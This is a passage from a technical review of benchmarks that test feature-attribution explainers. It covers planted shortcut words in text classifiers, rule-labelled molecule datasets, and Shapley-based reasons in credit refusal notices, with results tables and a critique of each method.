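Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Because the network was recurrent, the positions next to an article may also have carried information about it.

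In a variation, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. One network appeared to pass by putting almost all its attention on those articles, but this result did not carry over even to networks with the same design and training procedure. Over 11 training runs, the average share of attention on those articles was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

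Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- One word determines the label.
- One word determines the label, but only if a second word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by their order.

They checked the shortcuts in two ways. Networks trained with a shortcut had to correctly classify nearly all of a test set in which every text contained it. All of them scored at least 99.7%, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Networks trained on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts. They scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in the texts gave away the label.

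The table shows precision on short film reviews. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM processes the text in both directions.

| Explainer | Network | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, by length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradients, by length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
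| Plain gradients, averaged | BERT | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

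Gradient times input found the single-word shortcut every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. It could also pass on one shortcut and fail on another in the same model. On longer reviews, its precision in the LSTM was 1.00 for a single word but 0.35 for a word in context.

Small details of an explainer also mattered. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word has many slopes, which the explainer must combine into one score. Averaging them lets positive and negative slopes cancel, so slopes of 3 and −3 give a score of 0. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares avoids this and gives about 4.2. Switching from the first method to the second was enough to raise the precision of plain gradients in BERT from about 0.4 to 0.99 or more.

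Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it gives a known answer about what a model relies on, which human annotations can't. That answer is less certain for two-word shortcuts. Every text in the special test set contained both words, so a network could have scored 100% by reading only one of them. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by also putting single shortcut words into ordinary training texts without changing the labels. But a precision of 0.50 could partly reflect an LSTM that relied mainly on one word. The results also come from one training run per network, and Zhou and colleagues' experience with attention suggests that one run is too few.

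### Trained networks and real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, use patterns that already occur in real data. They label 50,000 molecules by seven rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings, and train graph networks to predict the labels. They argue that explainers should be able to recover a simple rule that a network has demonstrably learned before they are tested on more complex tasks.

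They checked in three ways whether their best network had learned the rules:

- They replaced the atoms in the pattern with carbon. The $F_1$ score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a structure of two joined rings. For a set of patterns that interfere with drug screening, it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%.
- They tested the network on molecules from another database and, for the simpler patterns, on random combinations of atoms. It recognized those patterns almost perfectly.
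- They scored the explainers only on correct predictions, which changed the results very little in nearly all cases.

The first check is a deletion test, so the benchmark partly depends on the method it offers an alternative to. The remaining 39.6% also suggests that the network sometimes used other evidence for the screening patterns.

The network's high scores are less convincing for the task of detecting rings of more than six atoms. Its weighted $F_1$ score, which averages the scores for the two classes, weighted by class size, was 93.0%. But only 5.7% of molecules have such a ring, so a network that always predicted "no" would score about 91.6%. If an explainer doesn't highlight the ring, the reason may be that the network usually fails to detect it.

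The table compares this trained network with the hand-set networks on which plain gradients failed. The hand-set scores are averages over 14 motifs, and the trained network's results are averages over the seven tasks. The first two columns of numbers are AUROC scores for ranking the pattern's atoms above the others. The last column covers molecules without a relevant pattern, where no atom's score should stand out, and gives the share in which none did.

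| Explainer | Hand-set networks | Trained network | Trained network, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 | 0.85 | 39% |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.989 | 0.83 | 48% |
| SubgraphX | 0.894 | 0.74 | 94% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.536 | 0.67 | 68% |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.85 | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 0.500 | 0.83 | 54% |

Neither failing nor passing on the hand-set networks reliably predicted how a method would do on the trained one. Plain gradients scored at chance on the hand-set networks but as well as integrated gradients on the trained one. On molecules without the pattern, every explainer in the table that was tested on the hand-set networks did almost perfectly, but integrated gradients passed on only 39% of such molecules with the trained network. The patterns and settings also differed, so the design of the network may not explain all of these changes.

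Even the 39% may not be due entirely to the explainer. A trained network can reach the answer "no boron" by giving some atoms more weight than others, and an attribution that showed this would fail the test. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully guarantee that the network relies only on the intended pattern. Matuszek and colleagues make the same criticism of their benchmark.

### Degrees of reliance and mixed texts

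*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often the cue appears, using classifiers trained with a coloured block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the pictures. It measures a classifier's reliance on the block as the gap between its accuracy on pictures without the block and its accuracy on a test set with the same share of blocks as the training set. The output of the paper's own explainer, which scores concepts rather than pixels, correlated with this gap at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another.

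The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance, though. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate without the block and 100% accurate with it. The gap is 2 percentage points if 10% of the test pictures have the block, and 20 points if all of them do. It grows tenfold even though the classifier treats each picture the same way. Using the same test pictures for every classifier would avoid this.

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) join sentences that a trained classifier has already labelled correctly, instead of planting a cue. When half the sentences are positive and half are negative, the researchers expect evidence for "positive" to lie only in the positive ones. Integrated gradients did best overall. The test works on an existing model without retraining, but a positive sentence can contain a negative word, and the model may treat a string of unrelated sentences differently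 from a normal text.

Success with planted cues, which the tester adds, may also overstate how well an explainer handles evidence that was there from the start. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments, SHAP scores were much better at locating the effects of added words than those of deleted words.

### Testing the refused application itself

The result of a single-deletion test does not have to carry over from another model, because the test uses the lender's own model and the application in question. But the test covers only the changes the tester makes, so the lender still has to choose changes that suit the purpose of the explanation.

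Shanklin and colleagues examine this choice for adverse action notices, the legally required lists of reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must be accurate, but the official interpretation of the rules doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them, and the lender needn't explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

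Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, calculates a Shapley value for each factor relative to an approved applicant, and lists the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain where the rejected applicant fell short. The bank's example instead used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

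Their main example involves an interaction. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are:

| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
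| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons, chosen by Shapley value, lists missed payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Single deletion selects credit history and credit use instead. This is better for an applicant who can correct only one factor but worse for an applicant who can correct two, because correcting credit history and credit use lowers the log-odds by only 4, while correcting missed payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5. Neither method selects the best pair, credit use and missed payments, which lowers the log-odds by 7.

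Shanklin and colleagues also point out that single deletion assigns no importance to either of two factors when each alone is enough to trigger a penalty. This is the same overlap problem as with the missed payment that two credit bureaus reported. It matters for preventing discrimination because a model could penalize an applicant for race through either of two features, and replacing only one would show no effect.

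A white-box check can't show whether a notice should be based on Shapley values or deletion effects. If the notice is meant to help applicants improve, the lender could test the possible corrections directly. Four factors form only six pairs, and even 12 factors form only 4,096 combinations, which most credit models could score quickly.
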